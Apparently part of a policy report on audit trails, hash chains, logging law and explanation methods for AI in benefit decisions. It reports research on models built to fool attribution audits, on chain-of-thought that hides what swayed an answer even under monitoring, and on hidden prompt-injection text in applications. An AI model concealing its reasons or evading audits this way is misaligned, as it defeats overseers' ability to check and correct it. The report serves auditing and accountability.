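The record of an approval should show what the person agreed to. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) imagines a firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The firm's policy requires a separate server to issue a permission that names the recipient and the attachment. For one email, the agent's log contains only a click on "confirm" in its own chat window, and the server has no matching permission. Zhao concludes that the email broke the policy, because a click shows that someone using the account pressed a button but not what they agreed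 to. At the benefit agency, an approval should likewise identify the claimant, the payment and the letter, and a separate system should store it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues built a prototype and tested it, mostly on artificial data. Recording a step took a median of about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes of storage, compared with 272 bytes for a plain log. The eight fields also made searches more precise. In one test, a text search for the automatic check on a dangerous command returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only the relevant entry. But the researchers wrote the test questions themselves and compared the prototype with a plain text log, not with the audit software that a large organisation might already own.

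### How a chain of hashes reveals tampering

An official who wants to hide the mistake in the claimant's case could change the date of the tax file from 20 May to 20 June. A chain of hashes makes such a change visible. Changing even one character of a text gives a completely different hash, and it isn't practical to find two texts with the same hash. Real hashes are long, so the examples below use short, invented ones.

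1. The software combines the first entry, the scoring of the claim, with a fixed starting value. It computes the hash 7c1e and stores it.
2. It combines the second entry, the officer's suspension, with 7c1e. The hash of the two together is b209.
3. It combines the third entry, the letter, with b209, which gives 4fd8.
4. To check the log, anyone can repeat the calculation from the beginning and compare the results with the stored hashes.

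After the official changes the date, the check fails at the first entry because it no longer produces 7c1e. If the official replaces 7c1e with the new hash, the second entry no longer matches its recorded hash, and so on to the end of the log. But someone who controls the whole log can recompute every hash in seconds, and the altered chain will pass. The agency therefore needs to send the latest hash regularly to someone outside its control, such as the national audit office. If the audit office has 4fd8 and the agency's chain now ends in 91aa, somebody has rewritten the chain.

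Ojewale and colleagues include a chain of this kind in a small open-source program. It can record training runs, requests to a model and human approvals, and its checker reports the first entry that doesn't match. They show that the program works, but report no trial in a real organisation and no measurements of its cost.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested what a chain detects by tampering with an artificial log of 10,000 entries at ten places. The chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those at the last entry, because no later hash depended on it. It never detected a fork, in which someone keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different people. The full design detected all the tampering, including forks. It seals entries in batches and publishes a hash of each batch on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, at an estimated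 cost of 2.30 dollars per 100,000 entries. The blockchain is meant for organisations that can't agree on whom to trust. A benefit agency already has an independent auditor, and Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a chain and storage that nobody can overwrite are enough for internal audits.

An unbroken hash chain doesn't prove that the entries were true when the software wrote them, so the claimant's false mismatch would pass every check. The chain also doesn't prove that the log is complete, because an event that nobody recorded leaves no gap. Zhao reports an experiment in which other researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain detected none of them, and a log kept outside that software detected all 28.

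The remedy is to compare the audit trail with a second record written by a different system. The agency's payment system, for example, records every suspension because it carries them out. If it shows 41 suspensions on 2 September and the audit trail contains 40, one is missing from the trail. The comparison should also look for entries in the trail for suspensions that never took place. Zhao points out that a single unapproved suspension disproves the claim that an officer approves every one, but confirming the claim requires evidence that no suspension is missing from both records.

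### Checking a model that stays secret

An agency sometimes wants outsiders to be able to confirm which model it used without seeing the model itself. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) discusses this problem in research funding, where applicants who knew the scoring instructions could write their proposals to suit the model. An applicant who loses may still suspect that the agency used a different model from the one it announced, or changed the score afterwards.

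Bicakci's design relies on a sealed area of a computer chip that even the computer's operator can't inspect. The agency first publishes hashes of the approved model, scoring criteria and instructions. When a proposal arrives, the software stores a hash of the original file, removes hidden text that might contain instructions to the model, and logs anything suspicious. The model scores the cleaned file inside the sealed area, and the chip signs a record that links the original file, the cleaned file, the model and criteria, the output and the time. A panel of people makes the final decision, and an appeal board can compare the signed record with the published hashes without seeing the criteria.

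Bicakci describes a design and reports no working version or measurements. The design would be valuable where replay is impossible, because the evidence of which model ran would outlast the model. It still depends on trusting the chip's manufacturer and whoever maintains the list of approved versions, and the agency should not maintain that list. Bicakci also states that the signature does not show whether the model is accurate or the criteria are fair. In a benefits case, the design could prove to the claimant that model 3.2 scored her claim, but she would still need to know that the model counted an income mismatch against her.

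### What the law requires agencies to log

European law requires less than the claimant's entry contains. The European Commission's *Article 12* says that high-risk AI systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to finding risks or substantial changes to the system, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the monitoring required of the organisation using the system. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, takes this to mean a log of the system's outputs, identifiers for each version of the data, and enough information to reconstruct how the model was built.

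Article 12 specifies what logs must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, those logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The Article gives no such list for a system that helps decide benefits. Technical standards may supply one, but in September 2026 the international standard on AI logging was still a final draft and its European counterpart was awaiting approval, as Zhao notes.

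Two other articles set how long the logs must be kept. Article 19, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers the provider that supplies the system, and the European Commission's *Article 26* covers the deployer that uses it. The provider and deployer must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, requires otherwise. All three articles are among the postponed rules on high-risk systems, so they apply to benefits, credit and hiring from 2 December 2027, and later for some older systems.

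Six months is too short a time to keep the logs of a decision that stops someone's income. The woman in the *Dun & Bradstreet* case was still in court more than five years after she first won. The words "under its control" create another risk, because if the supplier runs the system on its own computers, the agency may control none of the logs, and the supplier may delete them after six months.

Australia's requirement is broader but looser. The Australian Government's *Statement 4*, part of its technical standard for AI, says that agencies must "provide end-to-end auditability", meaning that someone can trace and inspect decisions throughout the system's life. It suggests logging the system version and any modification, with who made it, on what authority and why. These details are optional, on a list of what auditability "may include", and the list also has "enabling or disabling" the capture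 of inputs and outputs. An agency could therefore switch off the capture of inputs and still claim to have followed the suggestion, but nobody could trace the claimant's mismatch from the remaining records. Archive law may close this gap. Separate government guidance warns that prompts, inputs and raw outputs may be official records, which agencies must keep for periods that the National Archives sets.

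### Privacy and the cost of storage

The GDPR, however, requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. A full audit trail copies the claimant's income, address and family circumstances into another place where a thief or a curious employee might find them. It also contains information about staff, such as the six minutes officer 118 spent on the claim. That figure helps an auditor judge whether the review was real, but a manager could also use it to rank officers by speed. Ojewale and colleagues warn that audit logs should not become an excuse to watch workers or users, and they want access to the logs to be logged too.

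Their usual answer is to store descriptions and hashes in place of full text. That is reasonable for monitoring a system, but not for decisions that leave people worse off. If the agency had stored only a hash of the tax figure, nobody could have discovered that the figure was April's. A better approach is to vary how long the agency keeps the full entry. The invented agency could keep entries for decisions that harmed someone until every appeal and legal deadline has passed. It could delete entries for harmless flags after a year or two, and those for unflagged claims after a few months, except for a random sample of unflagged claims that auditors need.

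Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, so Bindschaedler and colleagues store the contents separately in encrypted form and put only their hashes in the chain. Destroying the key to an entry's contents makes them unreadable and leaves the chain intact. An agency can also let an auditor read some entries without revealing the rest. But Bindschaedler and colleagues don't guarantee that destroying a key counts as erasure under the GDPR. One difficulty is that someone could use the remaining hash to confirm a guess about the contents. If an entry contains only "income mismatch: 1", anyone can compute the hashes for 0 and 1 and see which matches, unless the software adds a random value before hashing.

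Storage is cheap. If an agent took 50 steps on each of the 40,000 claims, at 512 bytes a step, the log would grow by about one gigabyte a year. Adding five megabytes of documents per claim would bring the total to roughly 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Most of the expense is the staff time needed to secure the records, answer requests for access and search millions of entries when something goes wrong. If an agency doesn't budget for that work, it may be unable to use its records, even if they are complete.

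### Contract terms for a supplier's records

A supplier may hold the version history, the hidden prompts it adds and the only complete log. Once the agency has signed the contract, the supplier has little reason to hand them over. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, lists the main things to secure: audit rights, access to data, the ability to switch suppliers, and limits on what the supplier can withhold as a trade secret. Zhao adds that buyers should ask who writes each record and whether an auditor they appoint can obtain it. If a supplier advertises "tamper-proof logs", it should have to identify which record is written by something other than its own system.

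For the invented agency, the contract could require the supplier to:

- attach an exact version identifier to every output, and never change a version without a new identifier
- give a year's notice before withdrawing a version, and keep old and new running side by side long enough to compare them
- keep its logs for as long as the agency must keep its own, and deliver them in a readable format on request and when the contract ends
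- let the agency's auditor, regulators and courts inspect whatever it treats as secret
- leave a working copy of each version with a third party, for use in appeals and inquiries

The last term is the hardest to get, because a company that rents out a leading language model is unlikely to leave a copy with anyone, and a small agency has little bargaining power. Agencies that buy together may do better. An agency can also choose an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. These models are usually somewhat less capable than the best commercial ones, but nobody can withdraw a copy that the agency has saved. For reading bank statements, being able to rerun the model three years later may matter more than a small gain in accuracy. Caputo goes further and suggests that governments may need to build their own systems for core functions.

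### Whether AI needs a new kind of official record

In the United States, an agency that makes a rule or decides a case has to compile an administrative record of the information it considered, the alternatives and its reasons. Courts use it to judge whether the agency acted lawfully. Caputo argues that AI-assisted administration "requires a new kind of record". When an advanced model makes a decision, its reasons exist, if anywhere, in patterns of activity inside the model that people can't yet read. Asking the agency to explain them would encourage it to make up a plausible story afterwards.

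Caputo proposes a "Model and System Dossier", which would become part of the official record. It would cover what the system does and how much officials rely on it, its data, its test results for different groups, attempts to make it fail, plans for monitoring it, what explanations it can produce, every change made to it, who is responsible for it, and the supplier's terms. Someone challenging a decision could attack gaps in the dossier. If the agency had completed the dossier and passed an independent audit, courts would presume that the technical side of the decision was reasonable, although a challenger could still prove a specific fault.

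Caputo also wants some model updates to be treated as rule changes. Suppose the invented agency replaces model 3.2 with model 3.3, which gives late reports twice the weight. No regulation has changed, but many more people will face checks. The agency would have to give public notice, update the dossier and explain the expected effects. The same would apply if an update shifted the reasons behind decisions or affected one group more than another, even if the number of flags stayed the same.

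One objection is that the dossier would add paperwork for agencies that already have too much. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". Caputo would require less for minor systems, and expects that one audit could support thousands of decisions. But he concedes that if the cost of auditing rises as fast as the complexity of the systems, the dossier will only add procedure and the proposal will have failed.

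The case for a new record is strongest for language models and weaker for the benefit agency's formula, whose reasons anyone can read. Even for the formula, the change log and the duty to announce important updates would be useful, because a claimant can't tell from her own letter that the rule has changed. The presumption in favour of audited systems is riskier. Model 3.2 could have passed a thorough audit in January and still have scored the claimant on the wrong month's pay in September. A court should therefore require the agency to produce the entry for her case as well as the dossier. If that entry is missing, the court should not presume anything about the decision.

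## Choosing an explanation method that is true to the system

The audit trail for the claimant's case shows what went into the model and what came out, but not which facts affected the output, so the agency also needs an explanation method. Methods differ in what they compute, how much they cost to run and who can use the results, and some give reasons that had little to do with the output. A *faithful explanation* names what produced the output. Nobody can tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it, because an unfaithful one can also sound plausible, so the agency should prefer methods whose results it can check against the system.

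### Models simple enough to read

The most dependable choice is a model that needs no separate explanation method, such as a short formula, a short list of rules or a small decision tree. Anyone can see from the invented agency's formula that a late report adds 1.2 to z. The calculation itself is the explanation, and it costs almost nothing to produce for each case. Officers and auditors can use it directly, and staff can turn it into a letter for the claimant.

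Even a readable model can mislead when its inputs are correlated. If people who move house often also tend to report late, fitting can shift weight from one input to the other and still flag almost the same claims, so a weight of 1.2 on late reporting doesn't prove that late reporting matters in itself. "Readable" also tends to mean readable by specialists. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, reports that banks often choose simple models, but mainly so that their developers can understand and improve them.

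People have long disagreed about whether readable models are less accurate. A complex model can pick up combinations that a weighted sum misses, such as a mismatch that matters only for people with two jobs, so many engineers expect it to predict better. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations making high-stakes decisions should stop explaining opaque models after the fact and use readable ones, because the two are often about equally accurate on well-organised records. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) takes a similar view of credit scoring, where logistic regression and decision trees remain competitive and the harm of being wrong without knowing why outweighs the benefit of a little extra accuracy. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, point out that many different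 models usually fit the same data about equally well. If one of them is readable, accuracy is no reason to choose an opaque one. But there may be no readable model among them, and for free text or images there rarely is one.

The agency can settle the question for its own claims by building both kinds of model and testing them on the same past cases. Suppose the formula finds 3,025 errors in 5,500 flags, and a complex model finds 3,080 with the same number of flags. Choosing the readable formula would then mean missing 55 more errors a year, which a minister could reasonably accept. If the complex model found 4,000, the agency would have a serious reason to use it, and would need another way to explain its results.

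### Feature attribution

*Feature attribution* divides a model's output among its inputs to show how much each contributed. The best-known version uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its members. The software starts from a reference case, often the average claimant, and switches the facts one at a time to the real claimant's values, noting how far each switch moves the output. The movement can depend on the order of the switches, so the software averages over every possible order. In symbols, the contribution of fact i is:

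φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of facts, S is a group of facts that doesn't include fact i, and |S| is its size. v(S) is the model's output when the facts in S have the claimant's values and the others have the reference values. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the facts in which exactly the facts in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in the output when fact i joins the group. The sum runs over every group S.

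Suppose the agency's average claimant has 0.5 late reports, 0.25 income mismatches and 0.4 address changes. The formula gives that average a z of −2.0, and the claimant's own facts contribute:

- late reports: 1.2 × (2 − 0.5) = +1.8
- income mismatch: 0.8 × (1 − 0.25) = +0.6
- address changes: 0.5 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.2

Adding these to −2.0 gives 0.2, her actual z. The order of switching doesn't affect the contributions to z, because the formula only adds, but it does affect the contributions to the probability. Switching the mismatch first raises the probability from 12 to 20 per cent, while switching it last raises the probability from 40 to 55 per cent. Averaged over all orders, the mismatch contributes about 11 percentage points, the late reports 35 and the address −4.

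With three facts there are only eight groups to try, but each extra fact doubles the number, so the 17 inputs in the basic French model give 131,072. Software therefore takes shortcuts that suit particular kinds of model, or tries only a sample of the groups. LIME, a method that needs less computation, makes many slightly altered copies of a case and fits a simple formula to the model's outputs for them. Pathak (2026) notes in *TRACE* that because the alterations are random, a second run can give different reasons for the same decision. An agency would struggle to defend either set of reasons if it gave a claimant one in March and another in April.

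Attribution mainly serves engineers and auditors. An auditor can use it to find out whether address changes drive more of the flags for one group than for another. Most claimants could do nothing with "+1.8". Even lawyers had trouble with similar material. Górski describes research that showed them texts with marks on the passages that had most influenced an AI system's classification. The lawyers, who were used to facts and chains of argument, were unsure what to make of the marks.

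### Why correct attributions can disagree

An attribution always depends on the reference. Each row of this table is a correct account of the claimant's score:

| Compared with | Late reports | Income mismatch | Address changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claimant with none of the three | +2.4 | +0.8 | 0 |
| The average claimant | +1.8 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Claimants just under the threshold | +0.24 | +0.72 | −0.25 |

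The last row compares the claimant with claimants just under the threshold, assuming they average 1.8 late reports, 0.1 mismatches and 0.5 address changes. She stands out from them for her mismatch, so it becomes the main reason. But the mismatch was the agency's own mistake. If the agency named only the top reason, the choice of comparison group, which she never sees, would determine whether the explanation pointed her to that mistake or away from it.

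American lenders face this problem whenever they refuse credit, because they must give the applicant the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons by Shapley values. The procedure is illustrated with a very favourable reference profile, at the 75th percentile on every input. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) examine the procedure and argue for a reference close to the approval line, because the refusal notice is supposed to explain why this applicant fell short. That seems right for benefits decisions too.

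Attribution can hide the most useful reason. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 equally between credit history and credit use, giving each 2, so a notice with room for two reasons names missed payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either fact in the notice. If the lender had the applicant's credit use wrong, the notice would not prompt her to check it.

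Researchers have devised many tests of faithfulness, but these also give conflicting results. Shanklin and colleagues express eight of them in a common form and show that three can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test keeps only the facts that the explanation names and checks whether the score stays high. Another removes those facts and checks whether the score falls. For example, a system might flag anyone with either two late reports or a mismatch, and a claimant might have both. An explanation that names only the late reports would pass the first test, because they are enough to flag her, but fail the second, because the mismatch would still flag her without them. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the right test depends on what the explanation is for. A claimant wants to know what would change the result, so the agency should use the second test for her letter.

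*AGOP-IxG* (2026) compares attribution methods on artificial and real data. It finds that none is best in all the settings tested, and warns against choosing one by reputation.

A supplier can also manipulate attributions. Pathak cites work by Slack and colleagues, who built biased models that received harmless-looking explanations from SHAP, a popular program for computing Shapley values. This works because such programs test a model on artificial cases, many of which combine facts that no real person has. A model can be built to detect these cases and apply a harmless formula to them, while applying a discriminatory one to real people. To detect this, an auditor needs access to the model itself and should compare its results for real people who differ only in the sensitive fact.

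Even if a model is not designed to deceive, a supplier can still manipulate its explanations by trying several methods and references and keeping whichever gives the least awkward reasons. The agency should therefore fix the method, the reference and the number of reasons before launch, and treat any later change as a new version.

### Counterfactual explanations

The software finds a counterfactual explanation by changing facts in the recorded case and rerunning the model to see which changes would reverse the result. This takes a fraction of a second if the model is a formula. The explanation suits the person affected because it is about her own facts and the outcome, and she has no weights to interpret.

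Removing either the mismatch (which lowers the score to 0.35) or one late report (which lowers it to 0.27) would have cleared the claimant's flag. Many programs pick the smallest change to report, but whether one late report is a smaller change than one mismatch depends on how the designer measured distance. If the agency told her only about the late report, whose removal lowers the score further, she might never look at the tax figure. The letter should therefore include every single-fact change that would have reversed the result. Facts that the agency didn't get from the claimant should come first, since she hasn't had a chance to check them.

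Some counterfactuals are true but can't be acted on. Górski gives the example of a refused borrower who learns that the bank would have approved a person aged 50 or younger. She can't change her age, although the explanation might help her show discrimination in court.

For other claimants, no single change is enough to avoid a flag. With three late reports and a mismatch, the probability is 0.80. Removing the mismatch lowers it to 0.65 and removing one late report lowers it to 0.55, so the agency would still flag the claim in either case. Removing both lowers it to 0.35. A letter that named only the mismatch would be accurate, but the agency would still flag the claim if the claimant proved that the tax figure was wrong.

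*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studies this problem in seven sets of rules, including those for American food assistance, public housing and student aid. In one example, a family applying for public housing has assets above the 100,000 dollar limit and also owns a suitable home, either of which rules them out. A language model told them only about the assets, so if they brought those below the limit and reapplied, they would be refused because of the home. Arunkumar V checked every combination of facts that the rules allowed. In six of the seven sets, when a refusal had two or more independent reasons, correcting any one of them almost never helped. The study counted possible cases rather than real applicants, but its results show why an agency should search for combinations of changes as well as single changes.

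### Reasons written by a language model

Agencies may be tempted to let a language model write the explanation, because it produces fluent letters at very little cost. The decision it explains may have been made by rules, a formula or the model itself.

The public housing example was of the first kind. Arunkumar V collected 141,750 explanations from 20 language models, each given the rules, the case and the decision, and checked whether correcting the facts in the explanation could reverse the result. For refusals with several reasons, correcting those facts could reverse the result in 92 to 99 per cent of explanations from the leading commercial models, but in only 23 to 70 per cent of those from the smaller open models. With four or more independent reasons, the leading models averaged 84 per cent. Telling the weaker models to name every rule that applied helped considerably.

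The same study found that a common check, having language models rate explanations for correctness, is nearly worthless for this purpose. Three models gave high marks to 84 to 89 per cent of the explanations, and those marks hardly distinguished the explanations that would help from those that wouldn't. Judges did far better when asked whether acting on the explanation would work, and the best one ranked a working explanation above a failing one 97 per cent of the time. Arunkumar V concludes that the reasons should come from the decision rule itself, so the agency's software would compute them and the language model would only put them into words.

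When a language model makes the assessment itself, there is no separate rule to compute reasons from. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether such a model's own explanations help predict its answers. They had 18 models answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain each answer. Other models then predicted how each model would answer in a similar case, with and without the explanation. The explanations eliminated 11 to 37 per cent of the prediction errors. They also helped more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that other models lack.

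But 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations misled every predictor, and the rate was about 7 per cent for the most capable models. In one test, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the men and women were swapped, it steered the car into the men. If 7 per cent of an agency's letters were misleading in this way, 70 in every 1,000 claimants would argue against a reason that wasn't the real one.

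Models are worse at identifying what would change their own answers. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models asked for a counterfactual, a changed input that would produce a different answer, tended to propose much larger changes than necessary. When they tried to make a small change, it often failed to alter the answer. An agency should never print a model's counterfactual without first running the changed case.

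A stated reason may also be plainly false. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026), small open models chose between several short profiles and said what was missing from one they had rejected. In about 32 per cent of the specific complaints, the profile contained the item that the model said was missing. At the benefit agency, the equivalent would be a letter saying "you sent no payslip" to someone whose payslip is on file. A simple search could catch this error before the letter is posted. Rastogi also added the fact that the model had said was missing, to see whether the model would change its choice. In one group of three, the models changed their choice more often than when he added an irrelevant sentence, but a second group showed no clear effect. An irrelevant sentence also had more effect in the rejected profile than in one that the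 model hadn't mentioned, so part of the change may come from the act of editing the text.

### Visible reasoning

Many newer language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. It looks like a record of how the model reached its conclusion, and suppliers may offer it as one. Researchers usually test whether the record is accurate by adding a hint to the prompt, such as "the answer is C", and looking for cases where the hint changes the answer. If the reasoning in those cases doesn't mention the hint, it has left out something that affected the answer.

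*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports a 2025 test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint it was given about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open models. In 55.4 per cent of these cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer. In another 11.8 per cent, it mentioned the hint in neither the reasoning nor the answer. A claimant who saw only the answer would therefore have missed the hint's influence in about two-thirds of the cases.

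Whether a model's reasoning discloses an influence on its answer also depends on where the influence comes from. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models material that revealed the user's preferences, for example on politics. The material appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool that the model had apparently called, as when an agent fetches emails. For answers that followed the preference, they checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to follow it. Every model recorded this decision less often when the material came from a tool, and also when the preference was implicit in raw documents. The gap between messages and tools ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably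 close this gap.

This is a concern for the benefit agency's agent, which uses tools to read the raw documents in claimants' files. Something in them, such as a foreign surname on a bank statement, could sway an assessment without appearing in the agent's reasoning. Gema and colleagues studied users' opinions, not benefit claims, so the size of the effect on benefit assessments is unknown.

However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A model can follow a planted hint without any reasoning, but it may be unable to reconcile three months of bank statements without writing the steps down. An agency can check whether its own task requires such reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes three conditions for faithful reasoning: the reasoning alone is enough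 to determine the answer, it captures everything in the original material that affected the answer, and altering it changes the answer. If an engineer replaces a figure in the middle of the reasoning and the model still reaches the same total, it probably didn't rely on the written steps.

The reasoning is therefore more useful as evidence against a system than for it. If the reasoning contains "the claimant's neighbourhood has a lot of fraud", the agency has found a problem, but the neighbourhood may have mattered even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

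### Changing the input and running the system again

The most direct test of a language model's reasons is to change the input and see whether the answer changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automated this. In one case, a model had wrongly described what a short piece of code did, and an investigating program tested whether the variable names, "max" and "min", had caused the error. The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 runs with the original names, and in one run when they were changed to "a" and "b". An investigation like this runs 5 to 15 such experiments and costs one or two dollars, which is affordable for a decision to stop someone's income.

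The same researchers tested three tools that read a model's internal activity. All three had helped to find behaviour that researchers had deliberately planted in models, but none improved predictions of how changing the input would affect the model's ordinary behaviour. The agency therefore still needs to be able to run changed cases through the model, even if the supplier promises that its engineers can look inside it.

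Changed cases have to be realistic. If an engineer raises the income on a claimant's form but leaves her payslips unchanged, the model may react to the contradiction rather than the income. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that the explanations their program writes are often partly wrong. They rely only on the measured results of the experiments.

### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

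Some researchers think that even faithful explanations give people too little help in contesting decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues analyse counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors, a method that looks for facts that are enough to determine the result. Suppose LIME shows a refused borrower that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. That seems absurd and suggests that the model is wrong about some cases like hers. But it may still be right about her, so the bank has no reason to reverse her refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues prove versions of this for all three methods, and mention Shapley values only briefly, as even weaker for this purpose.

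They identify three kinds of evidence that, by the organisation's own standards, should overturn a decision. The simplest is a wrong fact whose correction changes the result, like the claimant's mismatch. Another is a relevant fact the system never considered, such as a hospital letter explaining why a report was late. The third is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the agency trains 20 versions of its model that differ only in arbitrary choices, and nine flag the claimant while 11 don't. If her facts are correct, a version picked at random has at least a 45 per cent chance of being wrong about her.

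They are right about what counts as proof, and the third kind of evidence deserves more use, since an agency could run the 20 versions for every case near the threshold. But people still need explanations. The claimant needed her payslips to show that the mismatch was false, and she knew to send them because the agency had told her about it. Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to be able to try corrected facts in the model, which amounts to letting them run their own counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) sets a sensible standard, that a person can contest a decision if she has enough information on which to base a demand that the organisation revoke it.

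Górski objects more broadly, calling technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" because organisations can satisfy the law with weights and formulas that consumers can't use. Like Muralidharan and Savulescu, he gives priority to justification. People accept a judgment that sets out the facts, the law and the reasoning that connects them, without expecting the judge to describe her neural activity or lapses of attention during the hearing. He wants banks to justify their decisions in the same way.

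His evidence supports part of this, because people do struggle with raw technical output and organisations have to translate it. But the invented agency's good letter contains no weights either, and it still describes what the model did. A justification alone can also hide the real reason, as with the imagined company that rejected applicants from outside one neighbourhood. Górski suggests that a language model, backed by a layer of logical rules, might write the justifications. That would make it even easier to produce a persuasive but untrue account. A letter needs both the justification and the facts that actually affected the result.

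### Whether officials do any better

Defenders of AI systems often reply that people's stated reasons are unreliable too. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) observes that people are used to evasive explanations such as "because that's how it's always been". Górski notes that intuition and personal bias can affect a judge's decision without appearing in the judgment. Psychological research also supports the defenders' claim. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. When asked why, none mentioned its position.

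The premise is probably true of officials, although shoppers choosing stockings are weak evidence about trained staff who must write reasons and face appeals. But it doesn't follow that agencies should accept unfaithful reasons from software. An officer's hidden prejudice affects only the claims she handles, and her colleagues may decide differently, whereas a hidden bias in a model affects all 40,000 claims. A model is also much easier to test, because it can reassess the same file with one fact changed, but an officer would remember the file.

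To compare its officers with the model fairly, an agency could take, for example, 200 old files and make a second copy of each with only the claimant's name or nationality changed. Different officers would assess the two copies, and the model would assess both. If the officers' decisions changed more often than the model's, and their written reasons never mentioned the name or nationality, the agency would have good grounds for preferring the model in that respect. Without such a comparison, the agency would only be guessing that its own staff also leave out what influenced their decisions.

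### What to require

The table shows which methods the invented agency could accept for each audience.

| Audience | Accept | Do not accept on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Person affected | The facts that moved the result, with every single change or smallest combination that would reverse it | Weights, attribution scores, or reasons from a language model that nobody has tested |
| Auditor | The model itself, attributions with a fixed method and reference, and the ability to run changed cases | The supplier's own explanations, or a model's visible reasoning |
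| Minister | Which facts drive results overall, and how often explanations fail the test | One persuasive example |
| Public | The readable formula or rules, or a plain account of the main factors with the test results | A statement that the system is "explainable" |

The test should have two parts. First, staff change each fact that the letter says would have altered the result, run the recorded version of the system, and check that the result changes. Then they change the facts that the letter leaves out. If changing any one of those alone reverses the result, the letter is incomplete. For a formula or a set of rules, software can run both checks before every letter goes out, and should hold back any letter that fails either one.

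A language model may answer differently each time, so the agency has to compare how often a behaviour occurs with and without a change. Karvonen and colleagues counted a change as a real influence if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as no influence if it moved it by 15 or less. An agency could start with those thresholds and test a random sample of decisions. If it tests 200 letters and finds no failures, it can be about 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below 1.5 per cent.

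For decisions that can leave people worse off, the agency should refuse to use a system if the supplier won't let it run changed cases on the version in use. It should also refuse if the explanations fail the test more often than a limit it set in advance, however accurate the system is. A claimant who receives a false reason wastes her one chance to object and can't know that she has.

A system refused for this purpose may still be suitable for others. A language model can search the claimant's bank statements and list each payment that might be wages, with the line it came from. An officer checks the list against the statements, and the readable formula or the benefit rules then determine the decision. The reasons in the letter come from the formula, the rules and the officer's findings, so nobody has to rely on the language model's explanation of its own output.

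## Where a person must decide

A *human decision point* is a step at which a named person must judge the case and can change the result. An officer who checks a language model's list against the bank statements is working at one. The idea is older than modern AI. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), a French law of 1978 barred courts from relying solely on automated processing when a decision involved assessing someone's behaviour. Canada now requires a person to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Such rules don't specify when the person sees the case or how long she has to study it, and both affect whether she can catch a mistake.

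### Six places for a person

The table shows six points at which the invented benefit agency could involve a person. The costs are based on 40,000 claims a year, 4,800 flags and 20 minutes for a full review.

| What the person does | Errors she can catch | Errors she can't catch | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the rule or threshold | A bad policy, such as a threshold that sends officers after thousands of correct claims | A wrong fact in one file | A few days of analysis and meetings |
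| Checks the inputs | Wrong or outdated facts, such as the claimant's false income mismatch | A badly chosen weight, or a relevant fact that isn't an input | 160 hours at two minutes per flagged claim |
| Judges every case before it takes effect | Wrong facts and unusual circumstances, in grants as well as refusals | Faults that show up only across many cases | 13,333 hours, or about nine full-time officers |
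| Judges only adverse or uncertain cases | The same, in the cases she sees | Errors in all the other cases | 1,600 hours if she sees every flagged claim |
| Samples decisions afterwards | Repeated faults and differences between groups | Most one-off errors, and harm that has already happened | 100 hours for 300 cases |
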